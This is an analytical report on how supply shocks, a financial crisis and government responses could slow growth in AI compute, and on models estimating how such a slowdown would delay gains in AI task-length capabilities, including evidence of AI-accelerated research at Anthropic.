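In practice, nobody could take the entire supply, so the figures in the right-hand column are upper limits. They also change quickly. As AI chips take up a larger share of advanced wafers, AI chipmakers will lose the advantage that protected them in earlier shortages.

Buyers could also pay several times the old price for processors, because processors make up only 13% of the component cost of an AI chip. A tenfold increase in their price would slightly more than double that cost, and many AI companies would probably pay it. But if Taiwan's factories closed, these companies would still be short of processors, whatever they were willing to pay.

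To prevent a shortage, stocks have to last until new supplies arrive. Chip factories had two to three months of emergency helium. Together with what they could still buy, this lasted until American supplies took over. In the shortage of 2021, the typical buyer of scarce chips had less than five days' stock. Nobody could keep enough AI chips to cover the three years it might take to replace Taiwan's chip production. A developer that owned such a stock would also want to use it immediately, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

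Alternative suppliers help only if they are independent of the one that fails. Buying chips from both Nvidia and AMD gives a developer little protection against a war in Taiwan, since TSMC makes both. Helium could become a similar problem. Wang (2026) warned in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that East Asian chipmakers now depend heavily on helium from the United States, which sold its national reserve in 2024. Qatar may not return to full production until 2029 or later. If American supplies failed before then, chipmakers would have far fewer alternative suppliers than they did in 2026.

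## Whether investment in AI would survive a financial crisis

A financial crisis would probably not stop AI development, but it could stop the yearly rise in spending that accounts for most of the growth in compute. Large technology companies used to pay for data centres from the cash their businesses generated. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. In earlier busts, investment in chip factories and telecoms fell by about half or more, and took from four to more than twenty years to regain its peak. Governments would probably rescue parts of the AI industry, but they are unlikely to replace private money on the present scale.

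### Who pays for AI compute

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's owner) made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

In June, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. Since GPT-4's release, spending had grown by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

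That forecast was about right. According to 张, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) that quarter was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, for a combined total of about −$26 billion. Alphabet's and Meta's turned negative two to four quarters earlier than their own trends implied, though Alphabet had also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPU chips. Negative free cash flow doesn't make the companies unprofitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life.

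The companies cover the shortfall by drawing on savings, borrowing and selling shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion from a share sale, according to The Decoder. The credit rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect their cash flow to recover until 2029.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, and pay for it with revenue and investors' money. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its $17 billion revenue. OpenAI has been further from covering its costs with revenue. In 2025 it had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors describes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2026 its revenue had tripled to an annual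 rate of over $40 billion, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*.

Investors are still willing to supply large sums. Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market listing in November and a private share sale alongside it had raised $119.5 billion, of which the company received about $117.6 billion before fees. Without help from revenue, that would pay for three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending, or a little over a year if its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

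### What a crisis would do to each source of money

A recession, higher interest rates and a fall in share prices often come together, but they affect different parts of this funding.

| Source of money | Recession | Higher interest rates | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow of large technology companies | Advertising and retail income falls | Little direct effect | Shareholders may demand spending cuts |
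| Debt | Lenders worry more about default | New loans cost more | Lenders see a smaller cushion against losses |
| Share sales | Investors expect lower profits | Bonds become more attractive than shares | Companies must sell more shares to raise the same sum |
| AI developers' revenue | Customers may use less AI | Little direct effect | Start-ups have less money to spend on AI |

A modest fall in income would now leave a large gap between Meta's operating cash flow and its capital spending. In the third quarter, its cash flow was $32.8 billion and its capital spending was $34.9 billion. If a recession reduced that cash flow by 20% and Meta didn't cut its spending, the quarterly shortfall would grow from $2.1 billion to $8.7 billion. Meta could borrow that much for a while, though five years ago it wouldn't have needed to borrow after a 20% fall.

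Higher interest rates add fairly little to the cost of AI chips, because borrowers pay off the chips within a few years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a typical deal, in which a company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion, at an average interest rate of about 6%, to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If the company repaid the debt in equal yearly instalments over the lease, a rate of 9% would make each instalment about 8% larger. Higher rates affect buildings more, because they take longer to pay off. The debt for a data centre in the same programme carries 7.75% interest, and three more percentage points would add about 14% to the instalments over a ten-year lease.

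Lenders would do far more damage by refusing to lend at all. Many of them rely on promises from the companies that supply AI developers. In the TPU deal, Broadcom, which sells the chips, has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this protection, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it, which will also be repaid last. Google has made similar promises for five data centres with $15.2 billion of debt. In October, Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on a second lease, worth $63 billion.

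These promises work well if one developer fails because a rival has a better model. But in an industry-wide slump, Broadcom's own sales would fall just as the developers it had guaranteed ran out of money. Suppliers also own shares in the developers. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and three other companies provided $26 billion, more than a fifth, of the money raised in Anthropic's listing.

Anthropic would enter a recession with large fixed bills and uncertain revenue. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company has commitments of more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure. About $448 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and many customers have no long-term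 contract. If a recession kept revenue at its present level, the annual commitments alone would exceed revenue by more than half.

The commitments are somewhat more flexible than they look. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic bought half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, and that either side can cancel its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Cancelling would help Anthropic survive, but the owner of the chips would have to find another customer and would be less likely to order more. It is also unclear how much a recession would reduce demand for AI, because some companies would cut their AI budgets while others might use more AI to avoid hiring.

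People in the industry disagree about whether a lack of money is already limiting compute. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Both could be right, because smaller cloud companies don't have Google's credit, and lenders charge them more unless a company like Google backs them.

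### The test of 2022

The most recent test of how AI investment responds to tighter money came in 2022. The US central bank raised interest rates from near zero to over 5% by mid-2023, and the Nasdaq share index fell by a third in 2022. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that the largest cloud companies' capital spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, after growing by more than a fifth in each of the previous two years. It then rose to $241 billion in 2024. Tighter money therefore seems to have stopped growth in these companies' total investment for about a year.

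Investment in AI hardly suffered. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023. It grew because ChatGPT had shown that customers wanted AI, and companies moved money to it from warehouses and ordinary servers. They could do this because AI chips were a small part of their budgets. AI now takes up most of those budgets, so companies have much less other spending to cut.

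(The growth from 2020 to 2022 also owed something to the pandemic boom in cloud computing, so spending might have paused in 2023 even without higher rates.)

### Epoch AI's forecast of slower investment

In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued that investment would slow even without a crisis. Because the returns are so uncertain, investors would proceed in steps. They might pay for ten times more compute, wait to see what the resulting products earned, and then decide whether to pay for another tenfold increase.

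Each step would also take longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute require building things that don't yet exist. Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each scale of investment by a single developer.

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
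| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. But each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time, which delays the date to about 2035.

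The five-year slip is surprisingly large. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give a delay of under two years. Epoch AI's figure is higher because it lets the delays accumulate from step to step, which makes the result sensitive to the estimated increase in lead time. Epoch AI wasn't sure of that estimate. In the essay, it mostly uses a year for each tenfold increase, but at one point it gives eight months as its estimate and calls four months plausible.

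Epoch AI gave several other reasons why the slowdown might be milder. Investors wouldn't have to wait for a product if better benchmarks could predict what a model would earn. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a determined builder can work much faster than usual, as xAI did in finishing the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, and thought it might have missed other obstacles, such as a shortage of trained workers.

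So far, spending has grown faster than the essay assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that compute spending was roughly tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, whose spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If its spending had grown 2.2-fold from the essay's mid-2025 estimate of $13 billion a year, it would have reached about $29 billion.

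The new figures show that the essay's starting growth rate was too low. The essay's figure of 2.2 can be compared with them because it was also a growth rate for annual spending, rather than for compute stock, the total amount of hardware a developer can use. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing OpenAI's $13 billion in spending by the $6 billion it had spent a year earlier. If spending kept tripling each year, $15 billion in 2025 would become $1 trillion in 2029.

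The spending figures are weaker evidence about the stock of computing power. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than under its long-term contracts, so some of the increase in its spending went on higher prices. Newer chips partly offset this by giving more computing power for each dollar. The two companies also grew partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Total capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and developers can't grow faster than the total for long.

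The new figures are a weak test of the forecast for 2035, because the longest delays in the table apply to investments of $300 billion, which no developer has made. OpenAI's plans suggest its spending growth will slow before then. It expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to 龙. If that covers the five years from 2026 and starts at $50 billion, spending would grow by a little under 60% a year. Even if it covers only the four years to 2029, spending would double each year instead of tripling. Companies tend to raise such plans, though, and OpenAI's previous figure was $665 billion.

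The essay seems to have been wrong about how cautious investors would be. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders committed nearly that much within months. They agreed to lend for data centres that hadn't been built yet. They release the money for chips in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on hardware deliveries, not on what Anthropic has earned from the last one. However, this happened during a boom, and lenders who didn't wait for returns in 2026 might well start to after a crash.

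### The busts of 2000 and 2008

Two earlier slumps give some idea of how far investment could fall. The figures in the table come from the trade associations for chipmakers, makers of chip-factory equipment and American telecoms companies, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| | Peak | Low | Fall | Back to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 32% | 2004 |
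| Chip-factory equipment sales | $48 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2002) | 58% | 2017 |
| US telecoms investment | About $118 billion (2000) | About $60 billion (2003) | About half | Still below it in 2022 |
| World chip sales | $256 billion (2007) | $226 billion (2009) | 11% | 2010 |
| Chip-factory equipment sales | $43 billion (2007) | $16 billion (2009) | 63% | 2011 |

Chipmakers cut investment much more than their customers cut chip purchases. A company with idle factories has no reason to build another, even if it still sells 90% of what it sold before. Similarly, cloud companies' orders for AI chips could collapse if developers' use of compute merely stopped growing, because the cloud companies would already have most of the chips they needed.

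The recovery was much quicker after 2008 because the crisis began in housing and banking, and demand for phones and computers soon grew again. As the incentive argument predicts, TSMC invested more in 2009 than in 2008, even though its customers cut their orders sharply early that year, and it more than doubled its investment in 2010.

After 2000 the problem lay in the industry itself. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, most of which sat unused. Their suppliers had encouraged this spending. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and lost heavily when many of them failed. Broadcom's promises to Anthropic's lenders carry a similar risk, although Anthropic has far more revenue than most of Lucent's failed customers did.

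AI companies have too little capacity, whereas telecoms companies had too much, but this difference may not last. Network equipment was scarce in 2000 too, and Cisco ordered parts well in advance to be sure of getting them. A few months later its customers stopped buying, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock.

Neither bust slowed progress in computing much. The cost of computing kept falling fast after 2000, according to Nordhaus, and the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers rose by about 65% in the year to November 2009. But computers improved in those years mainly because chips improved, and chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors on a reduced budget. Frontier training compute has grown mainly because developers spend more, so the same fall in investment would slow that growth much more.

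The table gives a simple calculation of how far computing capacity would fall behind its old path, assuming that capacity and yearly chip sales have both been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips keep getting 49% better value each year whatever happens to spending, and that no chips wear out.

| Spending on AI chips | Delay after two years | Delay after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves, regains its old level in the second year, then grows as before | 11 months | 13 months |
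| Falls to half by the second year and regains its old level in the fourth | 13 months | 23 months |
| Stays level for four years | 9 months | 20 months |

The first row resembles 2008, and the second resembles the aftermath of 2000. Four years of flat spending would cause nearly as long a delay as a four-year bust, because most of the loss comes from missing growth. Financial analysts expect nearly flat spending even without a crisis. In forecasts collected by Vanguard, the largest cloud companies spend $1.1–1.2 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030. But analysts have been far too cautious before. In January they expected spending of about $485 billion for 2026, and by July they expected $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

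The delay might be shorter than the table shows. In a slump Nvidia would probably have to lower its prices, and it could cut them a long way before selling at a loss, so each dollar would buy more chips. The hardware would also still be usable if the companies paying for it failed. If Anthropic defaulted on its TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines to another developer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so someone would almost certainly keep it running even if the original investors lost most of their money.

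After the dot-com crash of 2000, new companies bought unused fibre for a fraction of what it had cost to lay, which helped the internet recover. AI developers would benefit less from buying leftover chips after a crash, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades.

The time needed to build chip factories could make the delay longer. If chipmakers cancelled new factories during a two-year slump, developers that recovered their funding in the third year could buy chips only from existing factories. By Epoch AI's estimates, a new factory would take another four or five years.

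### Whether governments would step in

Governments have strong reasons to rescue AI companies. American officials see AI as a contest with China, and armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use it. Governments have rescued industries that mattered less to national security. In October 2008, less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system, and about $80 billion of it went to the car industry. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which provides $52 billion in subsidies and a 25% tax credit for chip factories, according to Enki AI's *AI Compute Financing, $35 B Apollo Deal for Anthropic*. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

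A government could support data centres without paying for them itself by guaranteeing developers' loans, as Broadcom and Google do now. It would lose money only if the developers defaulted. The central bank could also buy technology companies' bonds, as it promised to do for large companies in March 2020. This kind of support can start within days and would suit Microsoft or Alphabet, which are profitable and need only a working bond market.

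It would be less useful to a developer that investors no longer believed in. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that if one of the leading American developers failed, others would take its place. The government might change its mind in a crisis, but it could also decide that the country needed only one or two of these companies to survive to protect its lead.

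Direct subsidies on the necessary scale look very unlikely. The four largest spenders plan to invest about fourteen times as much in 2026 as the CHIPS Act provides in subsidies over several years. Subsidies are also slow. TSMC's grant for its Arizona factories became final more than two years after Congress passed the act. In a recession, a government would also have less tax revenue and more unemployed voters asking for help.

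At its height in the 1960s, the Apollo programme cost about 0.4% of US GDP a year. The same share today would be roughly $130 billion. That would be an unusually large sum for a government to spend on AI, and enough to keep several leading developers training large models. But it is less than a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest this year.

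## How long a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities

If compute falls a year behind, AI capabilities may fall behind by less than a year, because developers also improve their methods. In the most detailed published model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. Findings from late 2026 suggest that AI's help with research may be weakening that link, though nobody has measured by how much. After a temporary halt, progress would probably resume from roughly where it stopped, unless developers had built up a stock of unused chips or untested ideas.

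### A model of compute and task length

METR, a research group, tests AI models on tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues built their model on these two trends.

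They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the gain from better methods. Methods improve when researchers run experiments, so the growth of A depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experimental compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the rate at which methods improve soon settles at λ/β times that rate. The paper uses an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a fourfold yearly increase in experimental compute would improve methods about 3.7-fold a year.

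If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

The growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better methods found through more experiments. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

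The paper infers that γ is constant from the steady growth of both compute and the horizon. If the benefit of extra compute had been shrinking or growing, a steady rise in compute would not have produced a steady rise in the horizon. The paper estimates γ at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold.

Two smooth trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, since many things in AI grew smoothly over those years. The paper therefore also tests the relationship on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share almost the same methods, so A is roughly fixed and only C changes. If the relationship holds, a graph of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should show a rising straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

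A single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each model family's general level on each benchmark (an R-squared of 0.906). The analysis used 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Only the Llama models were measured on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than METR usually measures them.

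But the trend flattened for the largest models, which did worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Replacing each model's compute with the amount that a better-balanced model would have needed for the same result raised R-squared to 0.949, but a curve that flattens still fitted slightly better, at 0.972. The paper describes the evidence as broadly consistent with its theory but not decisive. Both families came out in 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length, so the test provides little evidence about that kind of training.

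### What the model predicts

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards, which delays when AI can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer at 80% reliability, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows.

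If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and the delays are even longer. For week-long tasks, the paper's forecast delay grows from two years to seven. The dates are uncertain because they depend so heavily on the shape of one curve.

A freeze in chip speed would remove about 27% of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, if developers did nothing to compensate. If growth in compute for experiments slowed in the same proportion, the horizon would grow at 73% of its old rate, and its doubling time would rise from seven months to 7 ÷ 0.73 = 9.6 months.

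METR has since revised its estimates. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon of recent models has doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. The table applies the same freeze to both rates. It starts from a horizon of one eight-hour day and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Doubling time before the freeze | Doubling time after it | Delay to month-long tasks | Delay to year-long tasks |
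|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9.6 months | 11 months | 21 months |
| 3.5 months | 4.8 months | 6 months | 10 months |

Faster progress halves the delay, because AI reaches each milestone sooner and the delay has less time to build up. But the 3.5-month row applies only if compute drives all of the faster pace. If compute still accounts only for the old seven-month doubling and changes in training methods account for the rest, a freeze in chip speed would raise the doubling time to only about 4.0 months and delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by a little over two months.

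The faster pace also makes the forecast of 2033 look too late. If the horizon is now about a day and doubles every 3.5 months, it will reach a month in early 2028, around when OpenAI's projected spending begins to slow. Most of the four-year delay would disappear, although the slowdown could still delay AI's ability to do longer tasks.

Developers could also delay the effect of a slowdown by giving training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI expects that this could keep frontier developers' training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows. In the model, the shift helps less than it seems to, because it takes compute away from experiments. Suppose training takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest, and a developer raises training's share to a half. Training compute rises fivefold, but experimental compute falls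 by 44%. The horizon becomes about 1.6 times as long, equal to around five months of progress at the old rate, and the developer can't repeat the shift.

### Whether compute or researchers limit better methods

The main equation leaves out researchers, on the assumption that they have more ideas than they have the compute to test, so only compute limits how fast methods improve. This assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

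In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, which their main model leaves out. The results barely change, even though they use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in finding better methods and experimental compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year and so has contributed little to the total.

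According to the paper, slowdowns in compute and hiring are likely to come together, because the same investment pays for both. This is plausible in a financial crisis, but much less so if a war closes chip factories in Taiwan, because AI companies in California could keep hiring.

AI systems that do research work could make research labour grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. By the appendix's formula, if effective research labour grew tenfold a year while compute had been growing fourfold, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by only about 28%. But this protection is limited because these AI systems also run on chips. In a severe shortage, a developer would have to divide the same hardware between running them, testing their ideas and serving customers.

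### How fast methods improve, and how much that depends on scale

Whitfill and colleagues inferred the rate of algorithmic progress from the growth of the horizon. If γ is 0.454, a horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year needs nearly fourteen times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew a little less than fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for better methods. This is close to the common estimate of threefold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

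A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that such figures greatly exaggerate progress in learning algorithms. Its author, who disclaims expertise in the subject, thinks that apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, better algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes much of the rest to better data, software tuned to particular chips, and gains that appear only as models get larger.

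Gains that come only with larger models would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. The usual measure counts these gains as algorithmic progress, so a developer that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged its models would seem to make such progress every year.

The share of progress that depends on scale varies with how people measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many innovations help more at larger scale but thinks this has little effect on companies' own estimates, because companies probably measure new methods every few months. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grew steadily between those points, a year of fivefold growth in training compute would raise the efficiency multiplier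 by only about 20%.

The transformer's advantage grew much faster. In the comparison that Epoch AI's newsletter cites, it grew roughly fourfold as compute increased thirtyfold. But that comparison used tiny models, and nobody outside the AI companies knows which example better resembles current methods. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would show which one does.

In at least one experiment, better data contributed more to progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold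 a year. Frontier developers use far more compute and have private data and methods, so their progress could easily be faster.

Some ways of improving training data need less compute than others. Having a large model write training examples for a smaller one takes a lot of compute, filtering web pages takes much less, and hiring experts mainly takes money. Some of this progress would therefore continue during a chip shortage, but a financial crisis might cut the budget for experts as well as for data centres.

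The falling cost of training AI models suggests that much progress can come from sources other than chips. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a small model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, a 600-fold reduction. The essay on algorithmic progress roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to tuned software and 8 to better data. On those guesses, hardware accounts for just over a quarter of the reduction, measured in doublings. But researchers had to find the better methods and data, and they did so while having much more compute for experiments each year.

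### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October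 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much stronger the full case is.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, while judging that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout, so METR couldn't observe what AI-assisted researchers could do without new chips.

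Doubling overall progress probably takes much more than twice the research labour, and Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods. If compute doesn't speed up, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
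3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour again, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra stresses how uncertain this estimate is, but Anthropic employees informally report a similar gain of about twelvefold. Cotra's calculation also illustrates how scarce compute limits AI researchers. If experiments matter as much as labour, ten times the labour with fixed experimental compute speeds up the search for better methods by only about 3.2 times.

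Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Multiplying labour by ten makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and multiplying compute by ten as well makes it ten times as fast. Adjusting for the extra compute lowers Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration to below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for the final training run.

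The acceleration may also have had a different cause. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic made the same change later, in which case AI assistance would explain much less of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that industry-wide progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived.

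These explanations imply different delays. If AI labour caused the recent acceleration, a compute slowdown would delay capabilities by less than Whitfill and colleagues' main equation predicts, at least while developers had enough chips to run their AI researchers. If Tadepalli is right, experimental compute still matters nearly as much as labour, and a chip shortage could undo much of the acceleration. If the acceleration came mostly from a switch to reinforcement learning, forecasters can learn little from it about how fast progress would continue without more compute.

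The model derives proportionality from a period when compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates, and in each case that condition no longer holds. The two are very likely still linked, but a forecaster can't safely use the ratio from that period to convert a loss of compute into a delay in months.

### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper, by the company's chief scientist, discloses the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first phase of training and before reinforcement learning.

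*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so nine months at the new rate reduce it about as much as five years at the old one. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow gradually, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute.

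This does not mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. The break doesn't appear in two broader capability indices. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesises that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

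The years before the break may be more useful for judging a compute slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Capabilities improved a great deal over the same period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

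When pretraining stalled, OpenAI made progress with reinforcement learning. That supports the view that developers find ways around obstacles, but reinforcement learning also uses compute, and OpenAI was adding chips throughout. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and cautioned that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

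### Whether progress would catch up after a halt

Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that progress lost during a halt in compute growth does not come back by itself. Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and methods have been becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, and then all compute stops growing for a year. Researchers could still run experiments on their existing chips. If β is 1, which fits the paper's remark that methods adjust to changes in compute within months, methods would become about 2.25 times as efficient that year instead of 3.5 times.

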